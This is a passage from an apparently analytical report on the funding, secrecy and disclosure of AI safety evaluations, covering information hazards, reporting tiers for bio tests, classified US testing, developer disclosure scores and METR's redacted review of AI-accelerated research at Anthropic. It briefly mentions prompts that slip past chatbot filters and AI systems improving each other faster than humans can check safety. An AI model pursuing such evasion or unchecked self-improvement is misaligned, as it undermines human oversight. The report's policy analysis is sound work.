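The estimate may overstate the cost of changing direction. NIH staff often used these calls to fill gaps, and scientists may have avoided those subjects for reasons unrelated to expertise. Some of the extra money would then compensate them for working on an unattractive subject. The cost is also likely to be lower for much of AI evaluation. A single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a computer scientist can switch from a biology quiz to a fairness quiz on the same computer. Myers's figure is probably a better guide to the cost of getting a virologist to run a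 trial with novices.

Targeted grants may still be worth the extra cost, because Myers found that they tended to attract more productive scientists. But the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, reports, citing the draft, that many scientists returned to their old interests when the award ended. A one-year grant might therefore produce a useful benchmark that no one goes on to update.

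Funders can avoid some of this cost by supporting people who have not yet chosen a subject. According to the tracker of machine-learning conferences, MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, was the lead organisation on 48 safety papers, more than any other organisation listed.

### Funders in the acknowledgments

The tracker team also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an author's employer, a credit for support or a passing mention. Open Philanthropy received credit for support in 120 papers, about 5% of those searched. The Long-Term Future Fund was next among philanthropies, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute received credit in 8.

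These are minimum figures. The search covered a fixed list of names, the affiliations on the first page and the first part of the acknowledgments, so it missed funders outside the list and credits deep in an appendix. The team estimates that the search missed about 10% of links to organisations. Authors may also leave funders out. Liu and colleagues thank Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and unnamed "additional collaborator organizations". If a philanthropy supports a fellowship programme and a fellow thanks only the programme, the philanthropy is not counted.

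A funding credit is also weak evidence of the funder's influence. A million-dollar grant and a small travel award each count once, and a researcher may have chosen the subject before applying for either.

### The dispute over funders' influence

Some critics think a small group of funders has turned attention from the harms AI already causes to catastrophes it might cause. Silva and Oduro argue that the AI safety community has shifted political attention in this direction through political and financial influence. They draw on Ahmed and colleagues (2023), who they say describe AI safety as an insular community with shared methods, a shared commitment to preventing long-term and catastrophic risks, and overlapping funding networks.

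Silva and Oduro describe how such influence could work. AI companies' safety frameworks list certain dangers, evaluators build tests for them, and the tests affect which later research can win grants and get published. A harm that the frameworks omit, such as racial discrimination, is then less likely to be tested for, and research on it is less likely to be funded or published.

The terms of the 2023 call support part of this criticism, since Open Philanthropy explicitly excluded tests of fairness from a $25 million programme. But it also excluded tests of alignment and of resistance to jailbreaks, which many people in AI safety consider central. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what agents could do, and it excluded other questions whether they came from fairness or safety researchers.

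Open Philanthropy defends its funding of capability tests by saying that it focuses on risks that could threaten billions of people and that governments could use the results. In 2025 it added that AI companies had promised to take precautions once their models reached certain abilities, and that nobody could hold them to those promises without accurate tests. This is a good reason to pay for the tests. But Silva and Oduro, drawing on Ahmed and colleagues, make the point that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and Open Philanthropy's defence does not address this.

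It is easier to check whether the money drew research away from present harms. In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed at 5% to 7% of accepted papers. But at the machine-learning and language conferences, where most AI researchers publish, their share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, while safety papers made up 6.4%. Myers's results make it unlikely that grants alone moved many established ethics researchers into safety, though the grants may have attracted students who would otherwise have gone into ethics.

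Most of the growth in safety papers went to technical work on models, which doesn't fit the critics' account or the funders' stated priorities very well. Hardly any of the safety papers Silva and Oduro studied were about the four catastrophic topics, and only 246 of the 2,182 had even one sentence mentioning harm to people or social groups. The criticism may be more accurate for government testing, where institutes adopted benchmarks that Open Philanthropy had paid for.

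The tracker's figures also suggest that established safety organisations and funders account for a shrinking share of the field. In 2019, 5 of 9 safety papers were linked to an organisation or funder on the tracker's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text were, or 16%. The 2019 share is unreliable because one paper more or less would change it by 11 percentage points, but the total for the whole period, about 600 linked papers, also points to a decline. If the team counted links the same way each year, about a third of the papers before 2026 were linked, and the share has since fallen by roughly half.

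Most of the recent growth has therefore come from researchers with no known tie to these funders, which weakens the claim that a few philanthropies paid for it. Those researchers can still depend on earlier grants without knowing it. If a university team with no safety funding tests a model on Cybench, its paper would count as independent in the tracker, even though Open Philanthropy paid for the benchmark.

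## Withholding results that could help attackers

A team can win a grant, run a careful test and still decide not to publish an alarming result. For example, if virologists worked out exactly which step of a dangerous procedure a chatbot can teach a beginner, governments would need the result, but publishing it could also help attackers.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He listed dozens of types, a few of which matter for tests of AI.

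A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The marking scheme for a virology test could be one, because it contains the correct answers. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Bostrom adds that just showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it, so a report that a model had succeeded at a dangerous task could be hazardous even if it didn't explain how.

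An attention hazard arises when publicity draws attackers to a promising idea, even one that is already public. Attackers have many options, and a large programme of virus tests shows them which one worries the experts. Deleting dangerous details from a paper does not solve this problem. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. Japan began its biological weapons programme after other powers publicly renounced such weapons in the Geneva protocols, which suggested that the weapons were useful. Al-Qaeda began its own programme after Americans expressed concern about bioterrorism.

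Bostrom also describes a hazard to the reputations of researchers who study topics that attract cranks. Able academics may avoid these topics, or study them with needlessly elaborate mathematics and equipment that a crank could not imitate. Either response would affect which risks get measured and how.

Lewis and colleagues argue that biologists' security rules were designed for dangerous materials and are poorly suited to dangerous information. American policy on dual-use research, which is research whose results can be used for good or harm, applied only to seven kinds of experiment on listed organisms, so hazardous work could easily fall outside it.

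They also point out that the danger of a fact depends on who might use it. If the only likely attackers are a few skilled teams, publishing an easy discovery adds little danger, because those teams would make it themselves. If there are many unskilled attackers, even an easy discovery might be one they could not make alone. Tests of whether chatbots help novices concern the unskilled group, so a detail useless to a state weapons programme may still be worth withholding.

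Decisions about whether to withhold results often come late, as two cases show. In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could do the same to smallpox, a related virus. Defenders replied that the paper was a useful warning, and it did prompt work on smallpox drugs. In 2011 two teams found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. An American advisory board recommended against publication, and the dispute drew in several governments and the World Health Organization. Lewis and colleagues warn that such public arguments draw attention to the disputed information and can reward researchers who want notoriety or citations.

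They therefore recommend predicting hazards before the work begins. This is sensible, but it moves the decision from whether to publish a result to whether to look for it, and outsiders rarely learn about projects that never started. Career incentives make a cautious researcher even less likely to start. Lewis and colleagues note that "tenure is seldom granted for papers the authors refrain from publishing".

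### Reporting tiers for biological tests

AI companies have proposed a middle course between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers. For eight of the 18, the right tier may depend on the test results.

| Tier | Who may see it | Usually in this tier | In this tier unless the result suggests otherwise |
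|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; area of biology; outline of the methods; participants' background; methods and results for public benchmarks; limitations | Models tested; sample tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Detailed methods | Full threat models; detailed interpretation; techniques for improving the model's performance |
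| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Training data; private sets of questions | Specific weaknesses in a model |

Suppose a company tests whether its chatbot helps novices grow a virus. The public would learn that this was a controlled trial in virology, how much experience the participants had and roughly how well they did. Trusted experts could also read the threat model, which describes how an attacker might get from the chatbot's advice to an outbreak. Only the developer and a few others would see any wording that got past the chatbot's filters. The Forum would allow details of such a weakness to be shared more widely after a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months.

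The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether to publish the techniques testers use to improve a model's performance, such as extra training or better tools. Many wanted to publish them. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a low score means the model is harmless or the testers didn't try very hard. The Forum suggests publishing at least a rough measure of effort, such as the number of hours spent. These tiers are only recommendations, and companies' system cards can be much vaguer about biological tests. A separate reporting standard, STREAM, sets out what reports on these tests should contain.

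For readers of the published record, the most important part of the scheme is that the results affect how much is published. The Forum says testers should normally name the models they tested, but not if a model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase the risk. If a model crosses a danger threshold, testers may decide to publish little more than an overall risk level. Some experts argue for publishing more detail when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. A safe result contains less that needs to be withheld, and outsiders need the details to check the claim.

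### How selective disclosure distorts the record

Decisions to withhold results can each be reasonable and still leave readers with a false picture. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 50 of 100 tests find a danger, and that testers publish 40% of the dangerous findings (20) but 90% of the reassuring ones (45). Danger would then appear in 20 of the 65 published results, or 31%, when the true share is 50%.

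In general, if the true share of dangerous findings is p, and testers publish dangerous findings at rate d and reassuring ones at rate r:

share in the public record = pd / (pd + (1 − p)r)

At these rates, half of published tests would show danger only once 69% of all tests did, so a government that waited for the published share to reach half would act late.

Journals may create the opposite bias if they prefer striking results, as the earlier argument about null results suggests. The table shows this effect with the rates reversed, then shows the result of applying both filters in turn.

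| | All tests | Security filter only | Preference for striking results only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a danger | 50 | 20 | 45 | 18 |
| Found no danger | 50 | 45 | 20 | 18 |
| Share that found a danger | 50% | 31% | 69% | 50% |

With both filters, just 36 of the 100 results are public, and the share is correct only because the invented rates mirror each other. Real filters would probably not cancel out so exactly, because they affect different findings. An editor may welcome a new way to make a chatbot insult people, while security reviewers would hold back evidence that it can help someone make a weapon. The published research could then overstate minor dangers and understate serious ones.

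If testers announced every test in advance, readers could see how many results were missing, but attackers could also guess what those results were. In the example with only the security filter, 30 of the 35 unpublished tests found a danger. An attacker who knew this could take a missing result as a reason to try that model. Bostrom makes a similar point about censorship, which can persuade an adversary that an idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Testers would reveal less if they decided how much detail to publish before they knew the result.

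We don't know what share of AI test results get published. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of scientists who destroyed their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly dangerous result. We have better evidence that companies disclose some alarming conclusions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

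So the bias may affect how much detail companies publish more than which conclusions they report. Under the Forum's tiers, a reassuring result could appear with its full analysis and sample tasks, while an alarming one might appear only as a risk level. Anyone who counted papers would find many reassuring studies and few alarming ones, even if the companies had reported every conclusion honestly.

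### Legal limits and proxy tasks

The law restricts running some tests as well as publishing them. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibit countries from developing or producing biological and chemical weapons. Both allow protective research, but a laboratory could not have volunteers make a weapon just to test whether a chatbot helped them.

The law on publishing results is looser. Since 1985, American policy has been to restrict the products of fundamental research as little as possible, and Germany's constitution protects freedom of research. Governments that want to restrict results must usually rely on classification or export controls, both of which critics consider unsuitable for biology. The Dutch government tried export controls on the bird flu work.

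A proxy task, such as growing a harmless virus, avoids many of these limits. Researchers can run such tests legally and publish far more about them, including examples that other scientists can criticise.

The drawback of proxy tests is that someone must judge how well success on a harmless task predicts success on the dangerous one. If a chatbot helps people grow a harmless virus, it might help equally with a lethal one, or the lethal one might require a skill that the test left out. To explain the difference, an expert would have to describe what makes the real task hard, which is the sort of information an attacker needs. The Frontier Model Forum therefore puts detailed interpretation of proxy tests in its trusted tier, so the public may see a score without the explanation of what it implies about the dangerous task.

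This may be one reason companies say they "could not rule out" a danger. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for policymakers, who may adopt ineffective measures if they act too early but leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Waiting for better evidence will not help much where the conclusive test would be illegal.

### Classified tests

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because American law treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. A company that wanted to know whether its model's answers about bomb design were correct would need someone with a security clearance to mark them. It could not publish the marked answers, and an academic without clearance could not repeat the test. The number of public papers is therefore almost useless as a measure of how thoroughly governments have tested models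 for nuclear risks.

It is less clear how much secrecy this risk needs. Lewis and colleagues point out that even with perfect knowledge, only a state or something like one could build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. Even if a chatbot revealed too much about bomb design, most people would still lack the materials. But nuclear secrecy also protects against states, which might be able to use a detail they were missing.

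In 2026 the American government extended secrecy to its testing of advanced AI models more generally. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. By early August the White House had finished a voluntary framework that gives the government 30 days to examine new models before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The White House also would not publish the framework itself, which was not classified, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

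Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to hand over the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. The refusal came in a letter dated 30 October and became news in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists what the government withheld, which was every one of the 30 records it had found, or 60 pages in all:

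| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; confidential government deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters about "trusted partners" with early access to a model | 46 | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential business information |
| A draft executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Confidential government deliberations or legal advice |

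The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The national security exemption covers only classified information, so either officials classified the framework after early August or the earlier description was wrong.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the test questions leaked, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn which abilities the government was able to detect. The government gave a different reason for keeping the framework's legal basis secret. It withheld the draft order only to protect its deliberations and legal advice, and did not argue that releasing it would help an attacker. The list of partners is withheld for both security and commercial confidentiality, and companies have their own reasons to want that confidentiality.

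Allen (2026) gives Protect Democracy's side in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Allen supports rigorous safety tests, but argues that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies may release products and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. The framework is officially voluntary, but its secrecy makes it hard to tell how much choice companies have. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning which risks the classified benchmarks cover, so academics who wanted to fill the gaps in government testing would have to guess where they were.

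### The case for secrecy

Some of the best evidence that withholding information works comes from AI models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes two models whose developers left certain viruses out of the training data. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks, and Evo 2, which models genomes, did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. When some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 on human viruses, it became better at predicting their sequences and at recognising coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

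These results suggest that leaving a dataset out of training can keep a model from gaining an ability. They also show that someone with the data can easily restore it. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore focus on new data that has not yet spread. They propose five levels of control. The lowest would cover the vast majority of biological data and impose no restrictions. The highest would include laboratory measurements showing that a change makes a potential pandemic virus more transmissible or deadly. The restrictions would lapse for any pathogen that was causing a major outbreak.

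The proposal matters for evaluation because a laboratory that tested whether a model could design a more transmissible virus would produce the kind of data that Bloomfield and colleagues most want to control. If the results ended up in the next model's training data, they could make that model more dangerous.

Their levels depend on the assumption that models need both a virus's genetic sequence and measurements of what the virus does. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, controls on laboratory measurements would achieve less.

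One recommendation for the most sensitive data is to use secure computing systems like those that hold health records in England. Approved researchers send their code to the data, and only outputs that pass a check can leave. Evaluators could use a similar system to let an outsider rerun a secret virology test on a company's model and publish the score without removing the questions from the system.

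### The costs of secrecy

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In 2013 researchers identified what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They published the discovery but, with the journal's agreement, withheld the genetic sequence because no treatment was known. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues conclude that withholding the sequence delayed an accurate assessment of the risk, and would have slowed work on a treatment if the toxin had needed one.

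Secrecy hid dangers in the earlier numerical example, but in this case it made the danger look greater than it was, because the alarming claim was public and the evidence needed to correct it was not. The same could happen with AI if a company announced that its model had crossed a danger threshold and gave no details. Outsiders would not be able to tell whether the model was dangerous or the test was bad.

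Bostrom also takes the benefits of openness seriously, warning that "secrecy breeds corruption" and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets brings status and power, so the people who decide what to keep secret may have personal reasons to withhold too much.

Withholding results also makes the subject hard for newcomers to learn. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* criticises the norms for sharing information among biosecurity specialists in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. The essay, based on research funded by Open Philanthropy, argues that the dangers are real but the caution is badly managed. Senior people disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and explaining why a topic is off limits can itself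 reveal sensitive information. Junior people therefore defer without hearing the reasons. One researcher quoted in the essay complains that many newcomers keep to a small "gospel" of approved ideas, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light.

The essay contrasts this with the lively online debate about AI alignment, where a student can read the main arguments, find a mistake and build a reputation by pointing it out. A student interested in biological risk has fewer such chances, which could be one reason so few biorisk papers are published, apart from any decision to suppress a particular result.

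Secrecy also means that outsiders must take the case for expensive precautions on trust. The essay's example is a proposal to stockpile powered respirators for a catastrophic pandemic. Enough for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at a low price of $500 each, and each lasts only about five years. To justify that expense, advocates would need to explain what sort of pandemic they fear and why ordinary masks would not be enough, but they may consider the explanation too dangerous to publish. According to one of the author's mentors, this secrecy has made other biosecurity experts suspicious and already caused a backlash.

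The essay proposes a manual on what is safe to discuss, a hotline for advice and a private online forum. A short manual for reading groups already existed, but one of its two writers said in a reply that it had not settled the matter. Some specialists thought it encouraged too much secrecy, while others worried that a document about dangerous information would draw attention to the subject.

In another reply, the head of a biosecurity grant programme attributed only part of the silence to information hazards. Writing things up also takes time, and organisations worry about their public image and their relationships with donors. These obstacles seemed easier to remove than the security problem. The reply suggests that some material stays private out of general caution, even though an attacker would have no use for it.

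A third commenter suggested defending policies with the least dangerous argument available. Protective equipment, for example, would also help in a natural pandemic or after a laboratory accident, so its advocates seldom need to describe a deliberate attack. This approach is harder for AI evaluators, because they are often trying to find out whether a chatbot would help someone carry out an attack.

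## What AI companies report about their own models

When a company decides whether to publish a test result, it worries that customers, regulators, rivals, journalists and lawyers may read it, as well as attackers. It can therefore have a strong reason to measure a risk and an equally strong reason to withhold the result.

### Reasons to test and reasons to publish

A company may want to know whether its chatbot makes lonely people dependent on it. Testing early would let it change the chatbot before anyone is harmed. But if it publishes a bad result, journalists may report it and injured users may cite it in court, while competitors that never ran the test look safer. The company might decide not to run the test at all, because a court could order it to hand over even unpublished results.

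| | Effect on testing | Effect on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Businesses may want evidence before they buy | Good scores help sales |
| Regulation | A rule may require a test | The rule may require a public report, a private one or none |
| Reputation | A test can prevent a scandal | A bad result can cause one |
| Liability | A test can find a fault before it hurts someone | A published fault can help someone sue |
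| Competition | Companies want to match their rivals' scores | Details may help rivals build better models |
| Recruitment | Researchers want interesting problems to work on | Researchers want papers with their names on them |

A company's motives conflict most over harms from ordinary use, because it can't blame them on criminals. Strauss and colleagues cite lawsuits that accuse Character.AI of making its chatbots addictive by design and encouraging self-harm among teenagers. They argue that a company's detailed records of how people use its products could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which no company wants to publicize. This is plausible, but they infer it from incentives and don't document a company that decided against a test for this reason.

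### Scores for disclosure

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined what developers disclose about seven effects of their models, from bias to energy use. They collected 186 reports that developers published with new models, and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from outsiders. Volunteers scored the sources by topic, according to how much detail they gave:

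- **0:** nothing, or only a general remark about the topic.
- **1:** a vague mention of a test, such as "we check for bias".
- **2:** a concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, with too little about the method.
- **3:** enough detail for a reader to understand the test properly or repeat it.

Two people scored 390 cases independently and agreed on 85% of them. The scale measures only disclosure, so a company that spent months testing for bias and published nothing would score 0, the same as a company that never tested. A full account of a badly designed test could score 3.

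Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, but the two averages are not quite comparable. A release report got a 0 for every topic it left out, and about two-thirds of the scores for release reports were zeros. An outside study of bias apparently did not get a 0 for ignoring energy use. The 0.77 also seems to include reports that developers published later. Release reports alone averaged about 0.56, or about 1.7 for the topics they covered. Reuel and colleagues also searched for peer-reviewed outside papers, and reviewers usually insist on a full description of the methods.

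These adjustments shrink the gap by about half, but it is still large, since 1.7 means that many developers who mentioned a topic gave no concrete result. The table shows how many of the 186 release reports covered each topic at all and how many outside results the team found. It counts a source once for each model the source tested.

| Topic | Release reports that covered it | Outside results |
|---|---|---|
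| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Energy use and emissions | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 15 (8%) | 0 |

Outsiders can test a chatbot for stereotypes by typing questions into it, but they can't find out what its developer paid the people who labelled the training data unless the developer discloses it. They can estimate energy use, but they often don't know how much computing power the developer used or where its data centres are.

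Scores also vary widely between developers. Google had the highest average, at 1.30, and xAI scored 0 on every topic for all three of its models. On energy use, Meta averaged 2.75, which suggests that companies can report it if they want to, but Anthropic scored 0 for all nine of its models.

### Less about energy and bias

Reuel and colleagues found that developers disclose less about several topics than they used to, especially energy use and bias. We weighted their quarterly averages by the number of models to get yearly scores. The score for energy use fell from 1.7 in 2022 to about 0.6 in 2023 and 2024, then to 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. The score for bias fell from 0.9 in 2022 and 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 2025.

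Some of this fall may come from a change in which companies released models. The sample includes 17 models from 2022 and 74 from 2024, and newcomers that disclosed little would have pulled the average down even if every older company had kept disclosing as much as before. Comparisons within a single company avoid this problem. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only mentioned them vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. The trend for bias may also have reversed, because the average rose back to 1.1 in the last quarter, based on 11 models.

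Companies sometimes publish results late. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after its release. Google and Mistral took between six and eighteen months to publish environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large. By then, many customers had already chosen a model.

To find out why, the team interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, five of them at for-profit companies. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another thought companies had stopped reporting on the environment because the subject had become touchy and they didn't want to look bad.

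The interviews also suggest why sensitive content gets the most attention. A university researcher said that businesses fear their chatbots will say something offensive and already consider this when they manage risk. Bias and unequal performance are less likely to embarrass them. Anyone can share a screenshot of an offensive reply, but nobody can tell from one conversation that a model works slightly worse for speakers of another language.

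Some gaps have causes other than a company's self-interest. Some interviewees complained that good tests for many of these topics don't exist, or that they lacked the staff to run them. Reuel and colleagues accept this explanation for privacy and the treatment of data workers, but not for energy use, because developers had reported that before.

Ten people are too few to show how common any motive is. The interviewers also showed them charts of the trends before asking for an explanation, so some answers may be informed guesses about the industry rather than accounts of decisions at their own companies. The remark about companies that don't want to look bad reads like a guess. The remark about downplaying bias is better evidence, because the speaker said "we".

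### Topics that companies study

Besides release reports, companies publish research papers. Strauss and colleagues, whose citation counts showed how heavily other researchers rely on company work, also used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 generative AI papers by the same companies and universities. Safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

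In that work, the companies focused on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies rely heavily on both to keep their products safe.

They then searched all the generative AI papers, including those outside the safety group, for words related to high-stakes uses of AI. About 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%) matched. These counts divide each paper among its authors' institutions, and some papers may count under more than one topic.

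| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
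| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Strauss and colleagues' figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that companies severely neglect these subjects. Proportionally, companies wrote much less than universities about medicine, misinformation and finance, about the same amount on most other topics, and twice as much on accuracy. Paying customers notice inaccuracy faster than other problems, so the pattern fits what the company employee told Reuel's team about product adoption.

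Commercial motives do less to explain the universities' low share. An academic studying chatbot addiction has no product to protect, yet Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either group on addiction or on relationships with chatbots. Academics may lack the data, since only the companies can see how millions of people use their chatbots over several months. Strauss and colleagues also make this point and want companies to give outside researchers access to the data.

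The keyword method makes all these numbers rough. For medicine, the team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about patients who ask a chatbot for a diagnosis. The keywords also matched papers that were not about risk. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were in the safety and reliability group. The team also left out system cards, in which companies report many of their biological tests and some tests for persuasion. The 4% describes company research papers and doesn't measure how much testing the companies do.

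### Late reports and blocked papers

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a fuller report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card three weeks after making the model publicly available. At an international summit in 2024, it had promised to report its models' abilities and its risk assessments publicly. Fortune (2025) reported in August that British lawmakers had accused Google of a breach of trust. OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks late.

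If Google's reply is accurate, the company measured the risks on time and only the publication was late. Outsiders could not check this during those three weeks, when people were already using the model.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

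Competition seems to have been the main motive. In 2017 Google researchers had published the design of the transformer, the type of model OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT. One current DeepMind researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing that work today. A former researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, thought the company now cared more about products and less about sharing research for the public good.

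ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind refuses to publish some papers at all, including comparisons with competitors that put Gemini in a bad light. This rule could affect the measurement of risks, though a delay to protect a new design need not. Suppose DeepMind researchers compared Gemini with a rival on ten risks, with one paper per risk, and Gemini did worse on four. If the company blocked those four papers, readers would see only the six comparisons in which Gemini did at least as well.

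The scientists spoke anonymously, and their accounts don't show how many papers DeepMind blocked or how many of those were about risks. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's output of papers on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, but output also fell at Microsoft and three of the universities, so some of DeepMind's decline may have had nothing to do with its rules.

### Redacted evidence at Anthropic

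A company can also let outsiders see its evidence and then limit what they publish. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to internal information so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The fear behind such estimates is that AI systems could improve one another faster than people can check the systems' safety.

METR spent eleven weeks estimating how fast Anthropic is improving its models, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let the team use its models for free.

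METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

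The public evidence alone leaves a lot of room for disagreement. METR's main estimate, based on a combined index of benchmark scores, was that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The redacted evidence might help a reader choose between these figures, but METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

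Anthropic's reason is hard to assess from outside because it fits both a safety motive and a commercial one. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, so is helping other developers speed up, but the same information would also be valuable to Anthropic's competitors. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company doesn't publish everything because some information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to give evaluators deep access and have them share their evidence and conclusions. The public then gets the judgement of someone who has seen the data, which is much better than the company's word alone. However, other researchers still can't check the reasoning, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may hesitate to offend the company.

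Redactions also don't show everything a company has withheld. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had no specific redactions to comment on, but it found that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic had summarised this evidence in the report, so it had nothing to redact.

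Anthropic's next risk report, in August, showed the benefit of outside access more clearly. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

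The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but called it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The public sentence may have been true, but it sounded more certain than the private estimate behind it. Readers could know this only because METR had seen both versions and was free to point out the difference.

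## Biosecurity: heavy restrictions and few laboratory trials

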